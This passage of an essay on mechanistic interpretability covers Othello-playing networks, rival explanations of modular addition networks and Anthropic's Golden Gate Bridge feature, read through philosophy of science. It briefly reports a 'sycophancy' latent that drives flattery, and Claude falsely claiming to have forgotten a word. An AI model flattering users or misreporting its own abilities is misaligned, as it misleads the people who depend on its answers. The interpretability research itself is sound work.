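where a, b and k are fixed numbers, and the score should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when p and r are both +1 or both −1. The scores for those two cases are a + b + k and −a − b + k, which add up to 2k, so k has to be positive. A disc is white when p and r differ. Those scores are a − b + k and −a + b + k, which also add up to 2k, so k has to be negative. No choice of numbers can satisfy both conditions.

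Real activations hold much more than two numbers, but this simplified picture explains why linear probes for colour did so badly. A non-linear probe can combine p and r, and Nanda suspected that the original probes had learned to do so. When he trained a linear probe only on positions with the same player to move, it was nearly perfect, because colour and owner then coincide.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically. At their best layers, linear probes were 75.0% accurate for colour and 99.6% accurate for "mine", "yours" and "empty", while non-linear probes for colour were 98.7% accurate. The researchers also intervened more simply, by adding a single vector at each layer instead of adjusting activations step by step. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding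 the "empty" direction erased a disc and cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

Part of the 99.6% does not depend on the later layers, since the same kind of probe already scored 90.9% at the earliest point tested. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing any probe's score with a floor, how well simple inputs already predict the answer, and a ceiling, how well the full input can predict it. In Othello the list of moves completely determines the board, so the ceiling is 100%, and the later layers closed most of the gap from 90.9%.

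The new categories also suit the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. If we swap the colour of every disc and let the other player move, the same moves are legal. A network that tracks discs this way can use one set of rules for both players.

### What the correction corrected

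Nanda and colleagues used the weights that Li and colleagues had published, so both studies examined the same network. The earlier measurements were also correct, and repeating the linear probe for colour would give the same poor score. The mistake was to infer from this score that the network had no linear representation of the board. That inference depended on the categories "black" and "white", which come from how people look at an Othello board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

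As Bhaskar's distinction leads us to expect, the transitive objects changed while the intransitive one did not. Nanda also made the new description from older materials, as Darwin did his theory, by working with the original weights, data and code. It would be the epistemic fallacy to say that the network acquired a linear representation of the board when Nanda relabelled the squares. Before then, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the non-linear probe was detecting an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both the original paper and the later correction, had expected the representation to be truly non-linear. The weights already determined which of them was right.

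Nanda and colleagues raise the objection that they have merely swapped one human preference for another. Suppose a network computes gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two bodies, and has a neuron whose value is that square. The neuron could be described as a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. They suggest that what counts as natural may be "in the eye of the beholder".

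The choice of name may be a matter of taste, but the network constrains which description is correct. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the activation, and what such a sum can pick out depends on the network. Attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, provide evidence that doesn't come from a probe's accuracy. Some heads in this network attend only to moves by the player about to play, and others only to the opponent's moves. These heads would be hard to explain if the network represented pieces as black or white.

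The correction was also narrow, since owners and colours carry the same information once we know whose turn it is. Li and colleagues were wrong only about the form of the representation. The network does track the board and use it, as they claimed.

Researchers have since redescribed the network again. The linear probes give 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, and nothing in that list shows that "D4 is mine" and "D4 is theirs" concern the same square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each status ("mine", "theirs" or "empty"). The probe turns the activation into a table of numbers B and scores each pairing as

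rᵀBf

It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, while the linear probes need 98,304. Interventions based on it also worked, and the older linear directions could be calculated from it.

Lee and colleagues suggest that directions may be projections of a richer structure. They designed their probe to return square vectors and status vectors whatever the network was like. The evidence is that such a constrained probe fits so well, and that its square vectors form a surface reflecting the rows and columns of the board. In this case the old description was correct but left out how the directions are related.

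### Many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account as two steps, in which the network first updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But the network has to work out the board from the whole list of moves each time. It can't take the previous board and change it after each move, as this account suggests and as a person following a game would. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves to do that, which can be 60, and this one has eight.

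In 2024, researchers traced the network neuron by neuron and found that it does much of this with local rules. One neuron, for example, is active when a player has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", since the player who has just moved is now the opponent. This is only a good guess, because it doesn't depend on who owned those discs, and later layers have to correct it when it is wrong. The neuron also works only in that part of the board, whereas a programmer would write one rule for captures and apply it everywhere.

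The second step looks similar. Neurons in three of the later layers detected about three quarters of the 1,036 arrangements of discs along a line that can make a move legal, almost without error. Many of these neurons served just one square, and removing a single neuron usually made little difference to the prediction. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a more compact method.

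Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. This becomes more common towards the end. With few empty squares left, checking whether a square is empty and what surrounds it may be enough to tell whether a move there is legal. But changing the represented board still changes the predicted moves late in the game, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

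These findings weaken the claim that the network has a compact model of Othello, but they don't restore the colour description. The rule about A4 marks discs as "theirs", so even the local rules classify discs by owner.

### Two tests from 2025

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue that networks trained on Othello do learn the layout of the board. They trained seven language models on the game and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The mapped activations were often very similar to the other model's, with a similarity score of 93.1% for GPT-2 and Bart, which have different designs. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probes provided.

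But for this comparison they used versions trained on only 20,000 games. With that many random games, GPT-2 predicted an illegal move 26.8% of the time and Bart 31.7%. Since two networks can be this similar while making so many mistakes, their similarity can't show that either has an accurate board, because they may just share some rough rules.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. To see how a trained network behaves when it has to learn something new, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network a little further on 100 examples, and looked at its answers for other positions. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same answer when two orders of play lead to the same board, and often different answers for different boards. The test depends only on whether two boards are the same,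 so it doesn't matter whether one describes them by colour or by owner.

Vafa and colleagues' Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The Othello networks tended to lump together different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, some drawings had mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves. Vafa and colleagues describe this as recovering "enough of" the board to calculate which moves are legal, and see the findings about local rules as support.

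Their test changes the network's weights, so, as they acknowledge, it measures how a network learns rather than what a fixed network computes. Another of their results also counts against their conclusion. On the new task of identifying whether black or white had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. Learning to predict moves had taught it something about the board that helped with the new task.

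Distinguishing such boards is also useful to a network trained on whole games, since two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes an Othello network trained "myopically", so that its computation at each move served only the next prediction. It represented the board much less well than an ordinarily trained network, but it also predicted moves less well, so the comparison is confounded.

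### One board or sixty-four squares?

"The board state" can mean an arrangement of discs in a game or something in the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends separating a representation's *content*, what it is about, from its *vehicle*, the part of the system that carries it. The content here is a single board, but even that depends on conventions the network never received, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls "bridge principles". These link each token to a square and determine how a list of moves produces a board.

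The vehicle looks less like a single thing. Different neurons update different squares, later neurons respond to patterns among a few squares, and near the end of the game the network can partly do without the board. But the squares share a common format, a single activation encodes them all, and Lee and colleagues could change several at once with almost no errors in the predicted moves.

"The board state" seems best read as a summary of 64 values, and the value for a single square seems a better candidate for an intransitive object than the whole board. The summary can still be right or wrong about the network, just as a report on "the weather in France" can be false even though the phrase doesn't name a single object. The board description fits the network well in the middle of a game and less well towards the end, when the probes become less accurate.

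Williams and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't expect one true way of dividing a network into parts, just as biologists study both cells and organs. The Othello network supports this, since accounts in terms of a board and of local rules can both be correct. But "black" and "white" don't give a third account at another level, because anyone who says that a fixed direction means "D4 is black" will be wrong at every other move.

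## The modular addition network and its rival explanations

Modular addition is a much smaller task than Othello, where nobody can run the network on every possible game. Researchers can give a trained modular addition network every possible input and read all its weights, yet they have published several accounts of how such networks work, some of which contradict each other.

The task is to add two whole numbers, a and b, and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, which is usually prime. With p = 7, for example, 3 + 6 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2. Hours on a clock work the same way with p = 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1.

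### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions. The network first memorised these, and learned to answer the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this late improvement "grokking", and the team analysed the network's internal computations to explain it.

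On their account, the network turns each number into an angle. It places a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle once, in order. With k = 2 each step is twice as long, so they go round twice. The network combines the angles for a and b, and then gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

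A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Because p is prime, this happens only when c is the right answer. The network does this for a few frequencies at once and adds up the scores. With p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, two frequencies give these scores:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 |
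| 0 and 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.377 more than its neighbours. The second frequency puts 5 and 6 next to 2 and moves 1 and 3 further away. A wrong answer can come close to the peak on one circle, but only the right answer is at the peak on both, so the gap grows to 1.599. Adding k = 3 would give the right answer a score of 3 and every other answer a score of −0.5.

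Using several frequencies matters even more when p is large. With p = 113 and one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a tiny error could make the network choose the wrong one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.59.

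The team tested this account by replacing the network's final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. The sum explained 95% of the variance in the scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the network's loss, a measure of its error, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it.

The loss on unseen questions also fell when the cosines replaced the real scores. This is good evidence that the cosines produce the network's correct answers, but also shows that the formula isn't an exact copy of the network. The formula describes the main mechanism but leaves out some clutter that is just as much a part of the network.

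### The clock and the pizza

The formula for the scores doesn't show how the network combines the two angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two ways of combining them, based on networks trained with p = 59.

The "clock" adds the angles. This requires multiplication, because the cosine of a sum is

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and attention can supply the multiplication. The "pizza" takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle instead. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. In fact, the midpoint of every pair that adds up to 4 lies on the line through 2 and 8, so the line reveals the sum. The weakness is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre. The pairs 1 and 7, which add up to 8, and 2 and 8, which add up to 10, both end up there, and the pizza can't tell them apart.

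The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For 3 + 6 with p = 7 and k = 1, the factor is 0.223, so the right answer scores 0.223 instead of 1, and its neighbours score 0.139. With k = 2 the factor is 0.901, so the second circle makes up for the low scores from the first. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, the factor is 1 on both circles. Unlike a clock, a pizza therefore gives the right answer a score that depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

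This gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the clock and pizza formulas apart. They trained one network with ordinary attention and another with constant attention, which weights every token equally. The score for the right answer depended strongly on a − b in the constant-attention network and much less in the ordinary one. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. They then trained many more networks with attention settings between these two, and found that increasing attention shifted the networks from pizza to clock.

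If this is right, the two accounts describe different networks and so don't compete. Neither covers every network that learns the task. Only about a third of the team's one-layer transformers met its standard for arranging the numbers in circles.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally in practice. They examined what reaches the neurons after the attention step in one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. If attention had already added the angles, the 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs would form a ring, with all pairs that have the same sum at one point. In both networks the pairs formed a filled disc, which results from adding the two points instead. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in each case. The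 team found the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks.

The two teams describe the same stage of the same saved network in incompatible ways. The evidence for the disc is stronger at that stage, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the numbers there, while Zhong and colleagues mostly inferred the algorithm from the outputs. But the disc alone doesn't explain why the final scores of the two released networks depend so differently on a − b. The cosine formula for the scores can hold with either a ring or a disc, because both can produce scores that peak at the right answer.

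### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is a group operation. A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, in which every member has a partner that undoes it. The 120 ways to reorder five items also form a group. Doing one reordering and then another gives a third, which a network can learn to predict.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn such tasks by turning each member of the group into a matrix, a square table of numbers. Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination. Mathematicians call a set of matrices that works this way a *representation* of the group. To score a possible answer c, the network multiplies this combined matrix by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal of the result. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the product is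 then the matrix that changes nothing.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and their diagonal entries add up to 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This is twice the score in the earlier formula, so the matrix account is a more general description of the same algorithm. In a network trained on reorderings of five items, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that each test a simple condition, such as whether the combined reordering moves item 1 to place 5. This happens when the first reordering moves item 1 to some place and the second moves whatever is in that place to place 5. The neuron receives one number from each reordering, each 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the two numbers add up to zero if and only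 if the places match.

The reorderings that move item 1 to place 5 form a block of the group called a *coset*. There are 5 × 5 = 25 such cosets, one for each pairing of an item with a place, and knowing which of them contain a reordering is enough to identify it. The network can therefore find the correct reordering without multiplying matrices.

The researchers tested this by intervening on 128 networks. A neuron normally passes on only positive numbers, so it misses half the mismatches. When they made the neurons pass on the absolute value of every number, the average loss fell, which is expected under the coset account but not under the matrix account. Reversing the sign of the numbers from one reordering reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing the signs for both reorderings left it perfect.

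Stander and colleagues also proved that counting shared cosets can produce scores that correlate with the matrix scores. Good agreement between the matrix formula and the outputs was therefore not enough to decide between the accounts. The accounts conflict over the hidden layer. Chughtai and colleagues reported finding the product of the matrices there, but Stander and colleagues found no sign of it except in the simplest case, where each matrix is 1 or −1.

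Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. In a network trained on reorderings of four items, the weights contained four vectors at the corners of a tetrahedron. Each reordering corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners and leaves the tetrahedron looking the same. A representation describes each of these movements with a matrix, while a coset collects all the movements that take one corner to another. This explains how the two teams could find evidence of representations and of cosets in the same kind of network.

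The team also tested explanations more strictly, with a program that uses the weights and the explanation to calculate an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A false explanation can't inflate this guarantee, because the program also calculates how far the real network could depart from the explanation. Without an explanation, the program would have to try all 120 × 120 = 14,400 questions. The new explanation made it three times as fast, and the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on five items. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

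The guarantee still leaves more than half of the networks without strong support for the explanation. It also doesn't rule out other explanations, since a different one might yield an equally good guarantee.

### A looser remainder theorem

Some accounts describe a network more abstractly than the clock or the pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a few small remainders can identify a larger number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The theorem applies to this range because it contains 7 × 13 = 91 numbers.

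A prime can't be split up like this, but the team argue that networks do something similar with "approximate cosets", which are groups of numbers that lie close together on a circle. The table for 3 + 6 shows the idea. With k = 1, the candidates with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3. With k = 2, they are 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both groups.

The researchers first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever p could be factored into smaller numbers. Networks trained with 66 instead of a prime did use frequencies that fit its factors more often, but they also used frequencies that didn't fit, and the neurons for both behaved alike. So the researchers loosened the theorem, one of their transitive objects, to cover both cases.

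Even a description this loose makes predictions. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of p, and this matched what they found in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention. They described clocks and pizzas as different ways to carry out one strategy, just as two programs can search a maze in the same order but store their lists differently. A researcher can therefore be right about the strategy but wrong about the ring or the disc. Seven months later, several members of the team concluded that the clock doesn't occur in practice, but the general strategy didn't depend on the clock.

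Explanations may also seem to disagree because researchers measured different things. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs using products of waves in a and b, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs to the first-layer neurons using sums of waves. Each neuron replaces negative inputs with zero, and doing this to a sum of two waves creates products, so both fits could be correct.

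Modular multiplication seemed to need a different algorithm, because networks trained on it appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this appearance to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If we list the numbers in that order, we can multiply them by adding their positions. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. In this order, the network uses only a few frequencies, just like networks trained on addition. As with "mine" and "theirs" in Othello, a better choice of categories revealed a simpler pattern in the same weights.

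### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one explanation of a network can pass the usual tests. They used tiny networks that compute logical functions, so that they could list every candidate explanation and count those that passed. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. Several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

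It is easy to build an example by hand. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, which are each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It can do this with two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y)

h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

One interpretation is that h₁ detects whether at least one input is on, and h₂ whether both are. Another is that h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and h₂ cancels the count when it reaches two. Both interpretations give the right output for all four input combinations.

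An intervention can distinguish the two interpretations. When both inputs are on, h₁ is 2, and when only x is on, it is 1. A researcher can copy the 2 into a run where only x is on. If h₁ only means "at least one input is on", the output should stay at 1, but it rises to 2, as the counting interpretation predicts. If the researcher recorded only whether the output was above one half, the result would be the same before and after the change, which fits both interpretations.

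Some people might conclude from such results that there is no fact about which algorithm a network uses. This argument is stronger here than in chemistry, because someone unsure about the density of mercury can hope for a more accurate scale, while every weight in a tiny network is already known and nothing hidden is left to measure. Researchers also choose how much detail an algorithm leaves out. Joshi and colleagues take the more moderate view that evidence can at least establish what all equally good explanations share.

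The opposite answer is that there is a fact about which explanation is right, but the tests are too weak to find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has only one ur-explanation, and that matching the outputs is not enough to find it. In the cosine formula for the modular addition network, any one of the five frequencies is enough to rank the right answer first, so all 31 combinations of one or more frequencies would pass a test of accuracy. But removing any of the five from the real network made its loss much worse, so only the full set passes this stricter test.

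The second answer seems right about the conflicts between these accounts. Anyone can use the numbers in a saved file to compute whether a ring or a disc reaches the neurons. We would commit the epistemic fallacy if we inferred that the network has no definite mechanism from the fact that several explanations pass our tests.

The first answer is right that "the algorithm" may not refer to a single thing. The disc and the approximate remainder theorem can both be true of the same network, and no experiment could show which of them is *the* algorithm. A network could also contain two copies of a circuit, either of which would be enough alone. Some descriptions differ only in notation. If we read h₁ = 0 as "true", the neuron that detected "at least one" now detects "neither", though none of its numbers have changed.

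None of this makes the network indefinite. It would be indefinite only if two accounts could predict different activations, or different effects of an intervention, and still both pass every possible test. That can't happen with a network this small, because somebody could run it and see which prediction was wrong.

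## The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Researchers can run a modular addition network on every possible input, but they can't do this with a large language model. To learn what the model's activations stand for, they have to work from samples of text, a dictionary of latents and interventions. The best-known result of this kind comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The team found a latent that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised its value far above normal, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

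### One latent among 34 million

The team trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they may have left up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that activated at least once. The bridge latent is number 31,164,353 in that SAE.

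The texts that activated the latent most strongly nearly all name the bridge. The team also gave Claude the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in other languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. This latent had a higher average activation than any other in each language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. So the latent can't just be detecting the English words "Golden Gate".

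The team measured how specific the latent was by asking a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 of the latent's activations. A rating of 0 meant the label had nothing to do with the text, and 3 meant it cleanly identified the active words. Strong activations fitted the label very well. Weaker ones also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

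Templeton and colleagues give several possible reasons for this. A low value may represent low confidence that the text is about the bridge, or Claude may represent other landmarks as weaker examples of the same concept. The SAE may have failed to separate two patterns, or the label may be slightly wrong. We can't tell from the ratings whether the imprecision is in Claude, the SAE, or the label.

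The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming latents after their strongest examples. It argues that most of the time when the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. One suggestion in the post's discussion was to ignore activations below about half the maximum. The label would then fit better, but the weak activations would still need an explanation. Templeton and colleagues worry less about them because the largest activations affect the model's behavior most.

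A high rating also doesn't show how often the bridge comes up without activating the latent. The team found this harder to measure and offered the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check.

### What clamping changes

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude by "clamping" a latent, which means holding it at a chosen value while the model runs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure. The SAE rebuilds the activation with the chosen value in place of the latent's own, and the researcher adds back whatever the SAE had originally failed to rebuild. Everything else cancels out, so the new activation is

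x + (α − z)d

where x is the original activation, z is the latent's own value, α is the chosen value and d is the latent's column in the decoder. Suppose the latent's highest recorded value is 20 and it is inactive on the current token. Clamping it to ten times its maximum then adds 200 units along d.

Setting the bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation produced the "I am the bridge" behaviour. Other latents had equally recognisable effects, including one that was active on errors in computer code. With that latent at three times its maximum, Claude invented an error message for a correct program. At minus five times its maximum, Claude predicted the output a faulty program would have given without the fault.

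The latent's label came from texts that activated it, but the latent was clamped in conversations where it would otherwise have been inactive. SAE training also ignores the model's output, so the match between the label and the effects of clamping is significant because nothing guaranteed it.

The label describes when the SAE's encoder makes the latent active, but clamping pushes the model along the latent's decoder column. Clamping could therefore have the effects the label suggests even if the label is wrong about what activates the latent.

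### Two kinds of reference

"The Golden Gate Bridge feature" names something in Claude, and the words "Golden Gate Bridge" describe what that thing is about. We therefore have to check both that the label picks out a pattern in the network and that the pattern is about the bridge in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, which announced a public version of the clamped model, conflates these two relations by presenting "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge" as a combination of neurons.

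A latent's label can be wrong even when the latent tracks something definite. Templeton and colleagues first noticed the code-error latent on a Python variable misspelled as "rihgt". Labelling it "typos" would have been wrong, because the same misspelling in an English sentence did not activate it, but dividing by zero in a program did. The latent would have tracked programming errors under either name. In other cases there is no latent to label. Claude could list every London borough, yet the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

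Conversely, a label can be accurate even when it refers to something that doesn't exist. One of Claude's latents was active on ghosts, souls and angels, and its label may correctly describe that activity even if there are no ghosts.

The philosopher David Chalmers gives a subtler example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Another latent, labeled "sycophancy", is active when the model flatters people. But someone can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the label may correctly identify a pattern that drives flattery but is not about flattery.

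### What makes a pattern about a bridge?

Externalists think that what a state is about depends on its history and surroundings as well as on what it does inside the system. Chalmers cites Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where a different substance, XYZ, looks and behaves just like water. People there use the word "water" just as we do, but they are talking about XYZ.

We can adapt this to Claude. Imagine a planet with an exact replica of San Francisco, whose inhabitants write exactly the same texts about their own bridge. A company there trains a model with Claude's design on those texts and gets the same weights. On the externalist view, Claude's pattern is about our bridge and the other model's is about the replica. No experiment inside either network could reveal this difference, because the two models have identical activations and respond identically to clamping.

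Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend externalism about AI in their book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They start from theories of human language such as Saul Kripke's account of names. In Kripke's account, a name refers to whatever people first gave it to, and each later speaker picks it up from others in a chain. Cappelen and Dever propose to keep the general idea of such theories and remove the details that apply only to humans. A model that learned "Golden Gate Bridge" from people who were writing about the bridge could then belong to the same chain. If a computer fault happened to fill a blank file with the same weights, the resulting model would not belong to it. A strict externalist would say that the accidental model's pattern is not about any bridge, even though the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would predict its activity just as well.

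On this view, the pattern's content depends on the people who built the bridge, wrote about it and trained the model, but not on the researcher who later trains an SAE, so it is still intransitive in Bhaskar's sense.

Chalmers suggests that interpretability researchers can often avoid the problem by looking for "narrow" content, which depends only on the system's internal states. In Putnam's example, both populations could use the description "the clear liquid around here". For the bridge, the description might be "the famous red bridge in the city of that name". The two models share this content, which is enough to predict what they will write. This seems right for most engineering purposes, though it leaves open which bridge the model is writing about.

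Philosophers also disagree about what gives a state its content. Chalmers groups many of their theories under two kinds of principle. *Information* principles tie content to what normally causes the state, and *use* principles tie it to what the state causes. He thinks a full theory probably needs both. The texts and pictures that activated the bridge latent are evidence about its causes, and the clamping experiments are evidence about its effects.

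Even if the pattern is about the bridge, we don't yet know what Claude represents as true of it. Chalmers therefore distinguishes *conceptual interpretability*, which looks for concepts such as "Golden Gate Bridge", from *propositional interpretability*, which looks for whole propositions and the system's attitudes to them. Finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a model doesn't show whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", or whether it holds that proposition as a goal, a belief or a supposition.

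Chalmers's long-term proposal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's propositions and its attitudes to them. An SAE could supply a log of active latents, but other methods would be needed to determine how the concepts combine. He allows "generalized" attitudes, such as a thermostat's attitude to a temperature, so the proposal doesn't require first settling whether an AI has a mind. By this standard, Claude's remark that it was the bridge is weak evidence that it believed so, because clamping the feature supplied a topic and the rest of the model turned it into a sentence.

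### If you can spray it

Ian Hacking defended an argument for realism in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). A physicist told him about an experiment to look for quarks, in which researchers changed the electric charge on a ball of niobium by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that if you can spray them, they are real. Physicists may hold conflicting theories about electrons, but they can't sensibly doubt that electrons exist while building devices that use them to study something else.

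Steering resembles Hacking's example of spraying electrons onto a niobium ball. The researcher adds a multiple of a decoder column to Claude's activations, and Claude talks about the bridge. But it is less clear what this shows to be real, because a researcher can add *any* direction to an activation, and a large enough multiple of a meaningless one may also change the output. Hacking's argument needs a more predictable effect, like the change in the ball's charge when physicists spray it with electrons.

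The bridge latent has a predictable effect, but so does an instruction to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer, and that effect doesn't show that the instruction was already part of Claude. Like the instruction, the latent's decoder column is something the researcher brings to the model. Claude's disposition to respond to it in that way was there beforehand. Hacking's argument supports realism about this disposition more directly than about the latent.

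Hacking also required researchers to use the entity to study *something else*. Clamping a latent to check its label doesn't meet this requirement. A different experiment by Templeton and colleagues comes closer. They asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although a transformer can't do this. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When they clamped this latent to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. The researchers were using the latent to investigate an untrue answer.

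### How well latents steer

If using something is evidence for it, we should ask how well it works compared with other tools. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods on two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE latents. They gave the steered model ordinary instructions for each concept, and another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept.

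The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. An answer with a zero on any rating scores 0, so a model that can only talk about bridges does badly.

The team also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

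| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A very simple method, "difference in means", beat the SAE latents on both tests. The researcher averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the direction. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, scored 0.615 for steering.

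The comparison between detection and steering matters more than the ranking. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to choose a better latent for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. A direction that tracks a concept well often isn't the one that makes the model express it, so evidence about what Chalmers calls information can't replace evidence about use.

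Wu and colleagues attributed the SAEs' poor results partly to the labels, which a language model had written and which tended to describe particular words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this in May 2026 using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they looked for the tag that best matched the posts on which it was often active. They kept the 50 best matches among latents that also showed some sign of affecting the output.

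With these latents and labels, steering came close to LoRA's score and matched it for several sites, but written instructions still did better. Part of the improvement came from choosing better latents, since the chosen ones also beat random latents when both kept their old labels.

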